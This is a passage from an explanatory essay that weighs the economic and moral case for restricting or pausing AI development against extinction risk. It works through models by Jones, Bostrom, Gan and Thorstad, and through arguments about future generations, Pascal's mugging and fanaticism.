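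If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not use AI at all, even with log utility. An increase of one percentage point in the risk therefore changes the recommendation from 40 years of AI to none, and nobody knows what the risk is.

The answer also depends on how much a person consumes. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. That person would gain from an AI with a 2% annual risk, which the average American should refuse.

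### A single gamble

In the one-time-risk model, people compare two futures. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI it grows by 10%, but everyone may die on the day of adoption. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which the two futures have equal expected value:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (value without AI / value with AI).

The case of γ = 2 is short enough to work through. Utility in any year is 7 − 1/c. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year in all, half of it for the ordinary chance of dying. A constant 7 for ever is then worth 7/0.02 = 350. From this we subtract the 1/c, which shrinks faster when consumption grows faster:

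- without AI: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325
- with AI: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

This calculation shows why γ matters so much. Utility today is 6 and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that improvement anyway. An AI that gave everyone infinite consumption at once would be worth 350, which would raise the acceptable risk to only 7.1%. With γ at 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the acceptable risk is lower still. Log utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

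The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case. For the one-time-risk model, the top row uses a γ of 1.01.

| γ | Annual-risk model (1% a year) | One-time risk, 10% growth | One-time risk, infinite consumption | One-time risk, 10% growth and mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

These results are a partial answer to Andreessen's argument that AI could bring an unprecedented boom. If γ is 2 or more, no boom, however large, would justify a 10% chance of extinction. The cost of restriction does rise as AI becomes more powerful, but the part that comes from lost income soon stops rising.

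### Longer lives change the answer

In the last column, AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk then rises to more than a quarter, even when γ is 3. Jones says that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Medicine adds years of life, whereas wealth makes each year only slightly better.

In the worked case with γ at 2, the discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5% because people are less likely to die. The value with AI rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, and the acceptable risk becomes 1 − 325/458, or 29%. Nearly all of this comes from the lower discount rate. Even with no extra growth, longer lives alone would make a risk of about 25% acceptable.

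The conclusion depends on AI being the only way to get the medicine. If ordinary research would halve mortality anyway, the future without AI improves too, and Jones's equation gives an acceptable risk of about 4%. The case for a restriction therefore depends heavily on whether it stops medical AI or only the most powerful general systems.

Jones also tried giving more weight to the distant future. With γ at 3 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if lifespans stay the same, because more is at stake. If mortality halves, it rises from 27% to 91%. This second result depends partly on his assumption that birth rates stay constant, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, a planner who does not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%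 in exchange for the longer lives.

### A stricter verdict

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work if nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction. Their good outcome is even richer than Jones's, because they expect a fully automated economy to grow about as fast as computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year.

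Faster growth raises the acceptable risk only slightly when utility is bounded. In Jones's equation with γ at 2, the acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI raises growth to 10% and 6.2% if AI raises it to 25%. Growiec and Prettner say that only unbounded utility overturns their result, which agrees with what Jones found for log utility. They describe the gain from AI as growth and abundance, while Jones's case for accepting much larger risks depends on longer lives. They also treat an AI takeover as irreversible and leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they consider their estimate of the danger conservative.

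For some well-known estimates of the risk, the assumption about AI's medical benefits alone determines whether the risk is acceptable. Ord's figures imply a 20% chance that human-level AI, if developed, ends in existential catastrophe. If γ is 2, that is four times the acceptable risk when AI brings only 10% growth, but well below the acceptable risk when AI also doubles lifespans.

All these limits assume that people who give up AI also escape its dangers. If a country bans AI and others don't, it might lose all the benefits at home but remove only half of the risk. With γ at 2, such a ban makes sense only if the total risk exceeds 9%, or 45% if AI would have halved mortality.

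### Waiting for a safer technology

Governments can also delay a technology without rejecting it, a choice Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. As Jones summarizes their result, it can be best to adopt a very promising but very damaging technology later if some of the damage is irreversible, because society may learn about the dangers while it can still prevent that damage.

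A variation on Jones's example shows how large the gain from learning can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is certain to kill everyone and a 90% chance that it is harmless. With γ at 2 and no medical benefits, adopting it now is worth 0.9 × 341.7, or about 308, which is less than the 325 from never adopting it. But if a year of testing would reveal which is true, waiting is worth about 339, because it gives up only a year of fast growth and removes the entire risk. If the test revealed nothing, waiting would give up that year of growth without reducing the risk.

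Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to Jones's annual-risk model. He also let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, whereas Jones's version has no growth without AI. Adding the 2% growth alone cuts the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15 when γ is close to 1, growth with AI is 10% and the annual risk is 1%.

He then considered a six-month pause before people use an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk. The pause lowers the annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, it does more harm than good. It helps only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. People with a low γ tolerate more risk, but they also use AI for much longer, so they gain more from making each year safer. Under Jones's formula, people with a γ of 2 stop using AI after about five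 years, so cutting the annual risk by a tenth lowers their total risk by only about half a percentage point.

Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if the annual risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His original table showed pauses of 5 and 13 years in some cases and none in many others. In August 2025 he added a correction, because an error in the code had made it return local optima when better answers existed. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in more cases, so the original table should not count as evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile. Houlden also cautions that he assumed a pause makes AI safer, which would require people to do safety research while they wait.

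### When standing still is dangerous

In Jones's models, a world without AI has no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If a dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops developing stays exposed to it. Growth can bring technical solutions sooner and make people rich enough to pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

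One model includes two kinds of risk. State risk comes from living with a technology, so it builds up over time. Transition risk comes from the experiments that lead to new technologies. Suppose a society will spend 50 years at a dangerous stage of development, with a state risk of 0.1% a year. The experiments needed to leave that stage carry a total risk of 1%, so the combined risk is about 6%. If the society develops twice as fast, it spends 25 years at that stage and the combined risk falls to about 3.5%.

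This assumes that the risk from the experiments stays at 1% when people hurry. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if the danger per year rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. Suppose doubling the pace quadruples the danger per year. The total risk from the experiments is then 2%, and the combined risk is 4.5%, which is still an improvement. But if the experiments carried a 5% risk to begin with, going faster raises the combined risk from 10% to 12.5%.

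Many people who fear AI think the main danger comes from building it, which puts them in this last case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of the paper is also about an acceleration that affects all sectors equally. It is a good argument against holding back technology in general, but it applies much less to restricting the most powerful AI systems while leaving vaccine research and the rest of the economy free to grow.

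### A one-year delay, counted in deaths

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or 62 million a year. If AI would lead to medicine that prevents half of these deaths, a restriction that delays the medicine by one year would result in 31 million more deaths. Introducing the medicine gradually would not reduce this number, because the delay would push every stage back by a year.

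Now suppose the year also gives researchers time to lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.5%. With 8 billion people alive, a fall of 0.5 percentage points saves 40 million lives on average, and the delay is worthwhile. If the same work lowers a risk of 1% to 0.9%, it saves 8 million lives, and the delay costs nearly four times as many as it saves. The break-even risk reduction is

31 million / 8 billion = 0.39 percentage points.

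That is more than twice the 0.17 points that a restriction costing 2% of GDP for ten years had to achieve. The loss of medical advances could easily be the largest harm from restricting AI.

The break-even risk reduction is proportional to the share of deaths that AI-developed medicine prevents. It is 0.78 points if the medicine prevents all deaths and 0.08 if it prevents a tenth of them. If there is only an even chance of getting the medicine, these numbers halve. The figure also depends on how much longer the people saved live. If each gains ten years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the 0.39 points fall to about 0.1.

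Jones's one-time-risk model produces a similar result in a different way. With γ = 2 and a 1% risk, delaying AI by a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.18 percentage points when AI brings only growth, or about 0.64 points when AI also halves mortality.

### Bostrom's case for moving soon

Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, shows that counting only people alive today can also support developing AI quickly. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition considering a risky operation. Everyone alive today will die without a medical revolution, and he thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could bring one about.

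His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is based on averages, and few people would want to act on it. Bostrom notes that hardly anyone would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore adds models in which later years count for less. At his medium discount rate of 3%, his simple comparison gives a limit of about 44%. He also applies a risk aversion coefficient of 0.26 to years of life. Jones applies γ only to consumption and gives extra years their full value, so his figures of more than 25%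 would also fall if people cared less about their second century than their first.

The next step in these models is to assume that safety research lowers the risk over time and calculate how long to wait. Waiting another year makes sense if it lowers the risk from AI by more than people's chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that the launch would succeed. Damon Binder had used a similar rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warned that selfish people would gamble more. For them, waiting carries the risk of dying of old age as well as the other extinction risks that humanity faces.

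With this rule, Bostrom finds that the best delay is shorter than ten years in most cases. It is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when research moves at a moderate speed.

He makes delay look too harmful by assuming a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. In a population of 8 billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 a day implies. The higher rate is reasonable as an average over the next 40 years, as today's population ages, but it overstates the harm of waiting for the next year or two. At a risk of 20%, a year of waiting is justified under his rate only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points, compared with about 0.6 points under the actual death rate.

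In many of the settings Bostrom models, the best plan is to quickly build a system powerful enough to be dangerous, then wait some months or a few years before putting it into wide use. He expects safety research to advance fastest once developers can study such a system directly. Tests during the pause help further, because developers can launch sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. If he is right, a restriction that slows AI research today imposes the delay too early. However, the plan requires someone to be able to stop at the critical moment, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

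Waiting also affects people differently, because the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says he has left out the interests of future generations.

### When a pause lowers the risk

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models pauses in more detail in two preprints from November 2026. One of them, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), considers a developer that divides its compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research. The danger consists of state risk from the present system and transition risk from building a stronger one. During a pause, the transition risk stops but the state risk continues. Safety research lowers the state risk and the risk from all later systems.

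A short pause therefore reduces the total risk if

m × A > w,

where m is the share of later risk that a month of safety research removes, A is the risk still ahead, and w is the risk of keeping the present system for another month. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds exposure. Early pauses work best in Gan's main example, because the present system is still fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. His period of rapid development lasts 18 months at full speed. A month's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points, while a pause after month 15.9 raises it. Later pauses can be better if stronger systems make safety research much more productive and earlier knowledge goes out of date.

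The main risk figures in this example are assumptions that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's worked example puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and 40% under a strict safety regime. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be, which gives an m of 8.3%. He acknowledges that nobody has measured m. Because he derives m from the assumed risk figures, his model is not independent evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

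Suppose the first month of a pause removes 8.3% of the total risk, as Gan assumes, but the total risk is only 1%. That month then lowers the risk by about 0.08 percentage points. About 0.065% of the world's population dies each month, so on these numbers a short pause would be narrowly justified even if AI could end all deaths. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the pause would not be justified unless AI did less for health.

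Because compute grows over time, a developer that pauses for a year returns with more chips and passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. The benefit disappears if the pause begins after month 12.8, and it could also disappear if moving faster makes each step more dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, permanently limiting the share of compute for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the developer spends longer at every dangerous stage.

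The delay also hurts customers. In one plan, the developer spends a year on safety research alone, then resumes development while still devoting all its spare compute to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in the main example. But customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan does not put the risk and the lost services into the same units, so his model cannot show whether the lower risk justifies the loss.

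### How growing compute weakens an agreement

A pause by one country lasts only until a rival catches up, so Gan (2026) asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long two rivals could keep an agreement to pause. Each would be tempted to continue AI development in secret, so monitoring has to make cheating unattractive without costing more than the agreement is worth.

The difficulty grows over time even if neither country cheats. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a country that cheated later would need less time to catch up. In the example, the country that is behind would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The other country would therefore have less time to notice and respond, and would need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain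 from cooperating. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it would not be possible if monitoring cost twice as much.

These dates rest on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. He says no evidence guides the figures for how much each country values its survival and its control over AI. The 75% risk and the 12-month catch-up time again come from the AI Futures Project. Even with enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk, a country that cheated at the start of the pause would escape detection for long enough to succeed 68% of the time.

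The estimated benefit of the agreement depends even more on what happens after one country completes its development safely. If the danger then ends everywhere, a 24-month pause with continued safety research leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the other country goes on to finish its own system, the chance is 79%. When both countries race at full speed, the chance is 80% under the first, more favourable assumption. The agreement delays development by two years in either case.

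## Future generations and the problem of tiny probabilities

Most of the calculations so far have included only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. If those lives matter too, the loss may be so large that almost any reduction in risk would justify almost any cost. Critics of restriction see that conclusion as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

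### How many people there could be

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people think the opposite. His reason was that civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

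In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom put numbers on this idea:

1. If the Earth supports a billion people for a billion years, they will live 10¹⁸ years between them.
2. At about 100 years each, that is 10¹⁶ lives, or 10 quadrillion.
3. Suppose a measure lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸.
4. It then saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives on average, or 100 million.

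This is the lowest of his estimates, because it leaves out space colonies and minds that run on computers.

In the previous section, a one-year delay to life-saving AI caused 31 million deaths and had to lower the risk of extinction by 0.39 percentage points to be worthwhile. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, the same delay has to lower the risk by only 0.3 millionths of a percentage point. Even a measure certain to kill a billion people would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.00001 percentage points.

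Bostrom suggests a rule he calls "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for altruists and accepts that there are other moral ends. If a government followed it strictly, the economic cost of restricting AI would hardly matter.

### Whether possible people count

Bostrom's calculation depends on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing overall, whoever enjoys it, so an additional happy person counts as a gain. Under a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. People who never exist don't lose anything, so extinction is then terrible because it kills 8 billion people, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. The choice between these views changes the stakes by a factor of more than a million.

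In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value. He says that citizens talk about being good ancestors and artists imagine others building on their ideas. These attitudes suggest that people care whether humanity continues, but they don't show that people care in proportion to the number of future lives. For example, someone can want grandchildren without thinking that twenty would be ten times as good as two.

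Both views have awkward consequences. On the total view, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. On a strict person-affecting view, it is hard to explain what is wrong with a policy that ruins the climate 200 years from now. The policy would also change who is born, so the people who suffered from it would not have existed without it.

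A person-affecting view does not guarantee moderate conclusions about AI either. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* notes that such views can also justify extreme gambles when there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that superintelligence would let everyone now alive live for a trillion years. Without discounting, that chance is worth a million years per person, far more than the average of 40 years each person would lose if the attempt killed them. Enormous numbers can therefore support rushing to build AI as well as restricting it.

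Discounting would make the future count for much less. At 1% a year, with a constant population, all later years together are worth about 100 times as much as this year. But Leigh points out that a 5% discount rate applied to lives makes Christopher Columbus's life worth more than those of all 8 billion people alive today. Economists discount future income partly because they expect people to be richer by then, and that reason doesn't apply to whole lives. A better reason to give distant centuries less weight is that humanity may not survive to see them.

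### If later centuries are dangerous too

The philosopher David Thorstad bases his criticism on that possibility. In *High risk, low reward*, he supposes that each century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) + v × (1 − r)² + … = v × (1 − r) / r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, the whole future has an expected value of only 4v. Suppose a measure halves this century's risk to 10% but leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. If humanity survives this century, it gets the century's value, v, plus an expected 4v from later centuries, or 5v in all. The measure raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so it is worth 0.1 × 5v, or 0.5v. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v.

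In this model, counting future generations multiplies the value of a risk reduction by about 1/r, where r is the extinction risk per century, if a century of human life is worth as much as the lives of everyone alive today. If the risk is 20% a century, the multiplier is 5, and the one-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.39. That strengthens the case for restriction, but far less than Bostrom's figure does. If the risk is 1% a century, the multiplier is 100, so people who are more optimistic about later centuries have more reason to protect the future.

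Thorstad also tries assumptions that favour spending on safety. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% per century and almost 50,000v when it is 0.2%. If every century has the same value but the measure cuts the risk by a tenth in all of them, it is worth only five-ninths of v when the risk is 20% per century.

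*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines Bostrom's calculation. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% or 20%. By their estimates, a reduction in risk that sounds tiny would require making the world about 100,000 times safer and keeping it that way for ten million centuries.

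A measure against one danger also leaves all the others in place. Thorstad reworks a study of biosecurity spending. The study's most favourable estimate was about 12 cents per year of life saved, but the cost rises to $50 when he includes a total extinction risk of 20% a century. A restriction on AI would likewise do nothing to prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

Supporters of the larger figures can reply that the present may be unusually dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilizations that acquire the power to destroy themselves and then either learn to control it or perish. If humanity is living through such a "time of perils" and the risk will soon become very low, surviving this century is worth much more. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 in each later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v, but that value falls to about 4,100v if the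 dangerous period lasts five centuries and about 150v if it lasts twenty.

The table shows how many lives reducing this century's risk saves on average, assuming 8 billion lives per century except in the last column.

| Risk reduction | Only people alive today | 20% risk in every century | 20% this century, then 1 in 10,000 | Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 points | 14 million | 68 million | 136 billion | 17 trillion |
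| 0.001 points | 80,000 | 400,000 | 800 million | 100 billion |
| 0.000001 points | 80 | 400 | 800,000 | 100 million |

Thorstad thinks there is little support for the idea that the danger will soon pass. But if most of the danger comes from the transition to superintelligent AI, it may end once people have built these systems safely and can use them against other threats. This argument supports a temporary restriction rather than a permanent ban, which would keep humanity in the dangerous period.

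### A mugger without a weapon

Even if the future is as large as Bostrom suggests, it may be wrong to let tiny probabilities of affecting it decide policy. Bostrom (2009) illustrates the problem with a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky first described the problem and gave it that name. In the dialogue, an unarmed mugger says that if Pascal hands over his wallet, he will use magic powers tomorrow to give Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion and values his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected return is then 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

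Someone raising money to prevent extinction could make the same argument as the mugger. A 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of saving 10¹⁶ future lives has the same expected value as saving one person for certain. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub, where a stranger asks for a drink, and replaces the magic with realistic guesses about how small everyday actions might affect humanity's future.

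Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any certain good v, some finite prize V is large enough that a chance ε of winning V is better than v. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sees no upper limit on value must accept this, because there is always a possible V greater than v/ε. If v is a million lives and ε is one in a billion, any prize of more than 10¹⁵ lives is enough, and Bostrom's future contains ten times that many.

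### The devil's deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is hard to reject fanaticism and keep the rest of our reasoning about risk. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

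The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with a good that is certain.
2. Suppose a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Each exchange is then an improvement.
3. A finite number of slight falls can bring the probability as close to zero as we like.
4. If B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A. So the last ticket is better than the first.

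Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts all four steps "reckless", which means almost exactly what Wilkinson means by "fanatical". To avoid recklessness, we have to reject the second step or the fourth.

They call rejecting the second step timidity. At some point, a timid person will refuse a tiny increase in risk no matter how much it increases the prize. Rejecting the fourth step makes our preferences non-transitive. We could prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, and a trader could then charge us a small fee for each exchange, leaving us with the option we started with and less money.

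Recklessness has problems beyond the mugging. Consider the St Petersburg gamble, which gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Someone who maximized expected value would therefore trade any prize they won for another play. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every reckless theory, including those that don't use expected value.

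They also argue that reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. A reckless government would therefore choose the AI policy with the best chance of producing, for instance, infinitely many happy lives. Neither Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives nor the economic cost would be relevant to that decision.

### The case for being fanatical

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He first questions the intuition against it. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Our instincts about small probabilities are evidently poor, and someone who dismisses a 1% risk of extinction without thinking about it may be making the same mistake.

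He then argues that multiplying all the stakes by the same number should not change which option is better. If saving one life for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, then saving 1,000 for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving 2,000. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept that an imperceptible change in probability can matter more than an astronomical change in the number of lives saved.

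He also argues that if we avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on the total value of the world, how much a policy can add depends on how close the world already is to that limit. That depends partly on how well people lived thousands of years ago. Two officials who agreed about everything to do with AI might therefore have to reach different decisions because they disagreed about how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

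These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks, but they don't make the mugging any more acceptable. A reader who is more certain that Pascal should keep his wallet than that Egyptian history is irrelevant to present choices can reject one of Wilkinson's principles instead of accepting his conclusion.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest solution is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this. Smith argues that nobody can calculate with unlimited precision, so any usable rule must allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson replies that if a margin of error lets us ignore probabilities below ε, applying the same margin again lets us ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on until we may ignore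 probabilities of any size.

Monton argues that people live only once, so they can't expect to repeat an unlikely gamble often enough to win. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns the whole world, where a great many people make decisions and some of their unlikely gambles will succeed. His reply is weaker when losing the gamble would mean human extinction, because nobody would be left to try again.

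A plain threshold also gives different answers depending on how we describe the outcomes. We could divide a 1% risk of extinction from AI into 10,000 detailed scenarios, each with a probability of one in a million. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, we would then ignore all of them and treat AI as safe.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only those at the two extremes, except to break ties. Extinction then counts if its total probability is above the threshold, however many ways it could happen. They still reject the repaired rule, because a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives would be no better than a chance of creating a single life if the first probability were just below the threshold and the second just above it. The rule also still allows a very unlikely prize to outweigh a certain good. With a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of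 a large enough prize beats any certain good.

Suppose we apply the repaired rule to AI policy with a threshold of 1 in 100,000. If the risk of extinction is 1% and a measure lowers it by one in a million, the reduction counts in full, because the risk is well above the threshold with or without the measure. But if the risk stays at 1% in every century, humanity has less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of surviving for more than about 1,150 centuries. We would therefore ignore everything that might happen after that, including most of Bostrom's billion years.

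### Limiting how much value there can be

We could instead count every probability, however small, and say that value, or the utility we assign to it, has an upper limit. Expected value then has a limit too, and the mugger can't keep raising his offer forever. This differs from the ceiling in Jones's models, which limited how good one person's year could be but not how many people there could be.

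Beckstead and Thomas test the idea that value has an upper limit by comparing two bets on a coin flip. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already very close to the limit, we should choose the first bet, giving up a 50% chance of 10⁷⁰ times as much happy life to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

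A limit on value can even encourage long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose citizens are almost sure that the past was good too. The citizens must choose between an action that helps everyone a little if the past was good and one that helps just a few people if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true and the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world is already close to the limit and helping everyone adds almost nothing, so acting on the conspiracy theory may be the better choice.

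The limit would also determine how much restriction is justified. If extinction can be at most 10 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today, the break-even risk reduction for the restriction that costs 2% of GDP for ten years falls from 0.17 to 0.017 percentage points. If extinction can be up to 1,000 times as bad, it falls to 0.00017 points. We could not determine which limit is right from any experiment or historical record.

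Another response is to stop relying on expected value calculations. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post about Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, argues that decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can sometimes ignore it without being irrational. Most governments would probably treat a Pascal's mugger this way. But this doesn't settle when the theory has stopped working, so a critic of AI restrictions could ignore it at a 1% risk of extinction, while a supporter might keep using it at one in a billion.

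### The dismal theorem

Economists met a related problem when studying climate change. Martin Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem" is about how poor humanity might become, not how many people might live. He considered fat-tailed uncertainty, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse.

Such uncertainty can make the expected loss unlimited. Suppose, as a simplified example, that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1-in-10,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and a 1-in-100,000 chance that it falls to a thousandth. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as today in the first case, 10,000 times in the second and a million times in the third. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 0.1, 1 and 10. If the pattern continues, the sum has no limit, so people today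 should be willing to give up almost everything to have slightly more in the worst cases.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probabilities must fall slowly enough, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If each step in the example were 1,000 times less likely than the one before, instead of ten times, the terms would be 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the sum would stay close to 0.11.

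Robert Pindyck, Martin's coauthor on the studies of multiple catastrophes, objected to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar has no limit. If that value is limited, the expected loss is finite even when the tail is fat. For example, if a dollar can never be worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth today, the sum in the example above is about 1.2. Pindyck also found that thin-tailed uncertainty can sometimes justify more spending than fat-tailed uncertainty, so we can't determine how much to spend just from knowing that the tail is fat.

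Jones gives death a utility of zero, so the most that people alive today can lose from extinction is the value of their remaining lives. Leigh notes that Jones's case for spending on AI safety points in the same direction as Weitzman's theorem without relying on it. The loss from extinction can grow without limit only if we count more and more future people, which leads back to Bostrom's argument and the objections to it.

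### When the objection applies to AI

A 1% risk of extinction from AI is too large to count as a Pascal's mugging, since it is 100 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave to the mugger's promise. Even a risk of 0.1% over a decade is about as large as an American's chance of dying in a car accident in that time, and people don't consider seat-belt laws fanatical. The United States also pays to watch for asteroids, where the yearly risk is a few in a million. Risks of that size can justify ordinary policies when the evidence is good and the measures are cheap.

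The Pascalian objection becomes serious when an estimate is thousands of times smaller still, or when it has no evidence behind it and matters only because the stakes are enormous. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal sensibly trusts the mugger less as he promises more money, but the mugger wins by raising the promise faster than Pascal lowers the probability. People who put the risk from AI at 1% or more don't need to raise the stakes this way, because the lives of the 8 billion people alive today are enough to make such a risk important.

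It is also hard to be sure that a risk is tiny. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a very low probability of disaster, most of the danger may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose an argument shows that the risk from AI is one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000. This reasoning needs care, since the mugger also reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible. It works for AI only if there is independent reason to think the risk would be as high as 1% if the argument failed.

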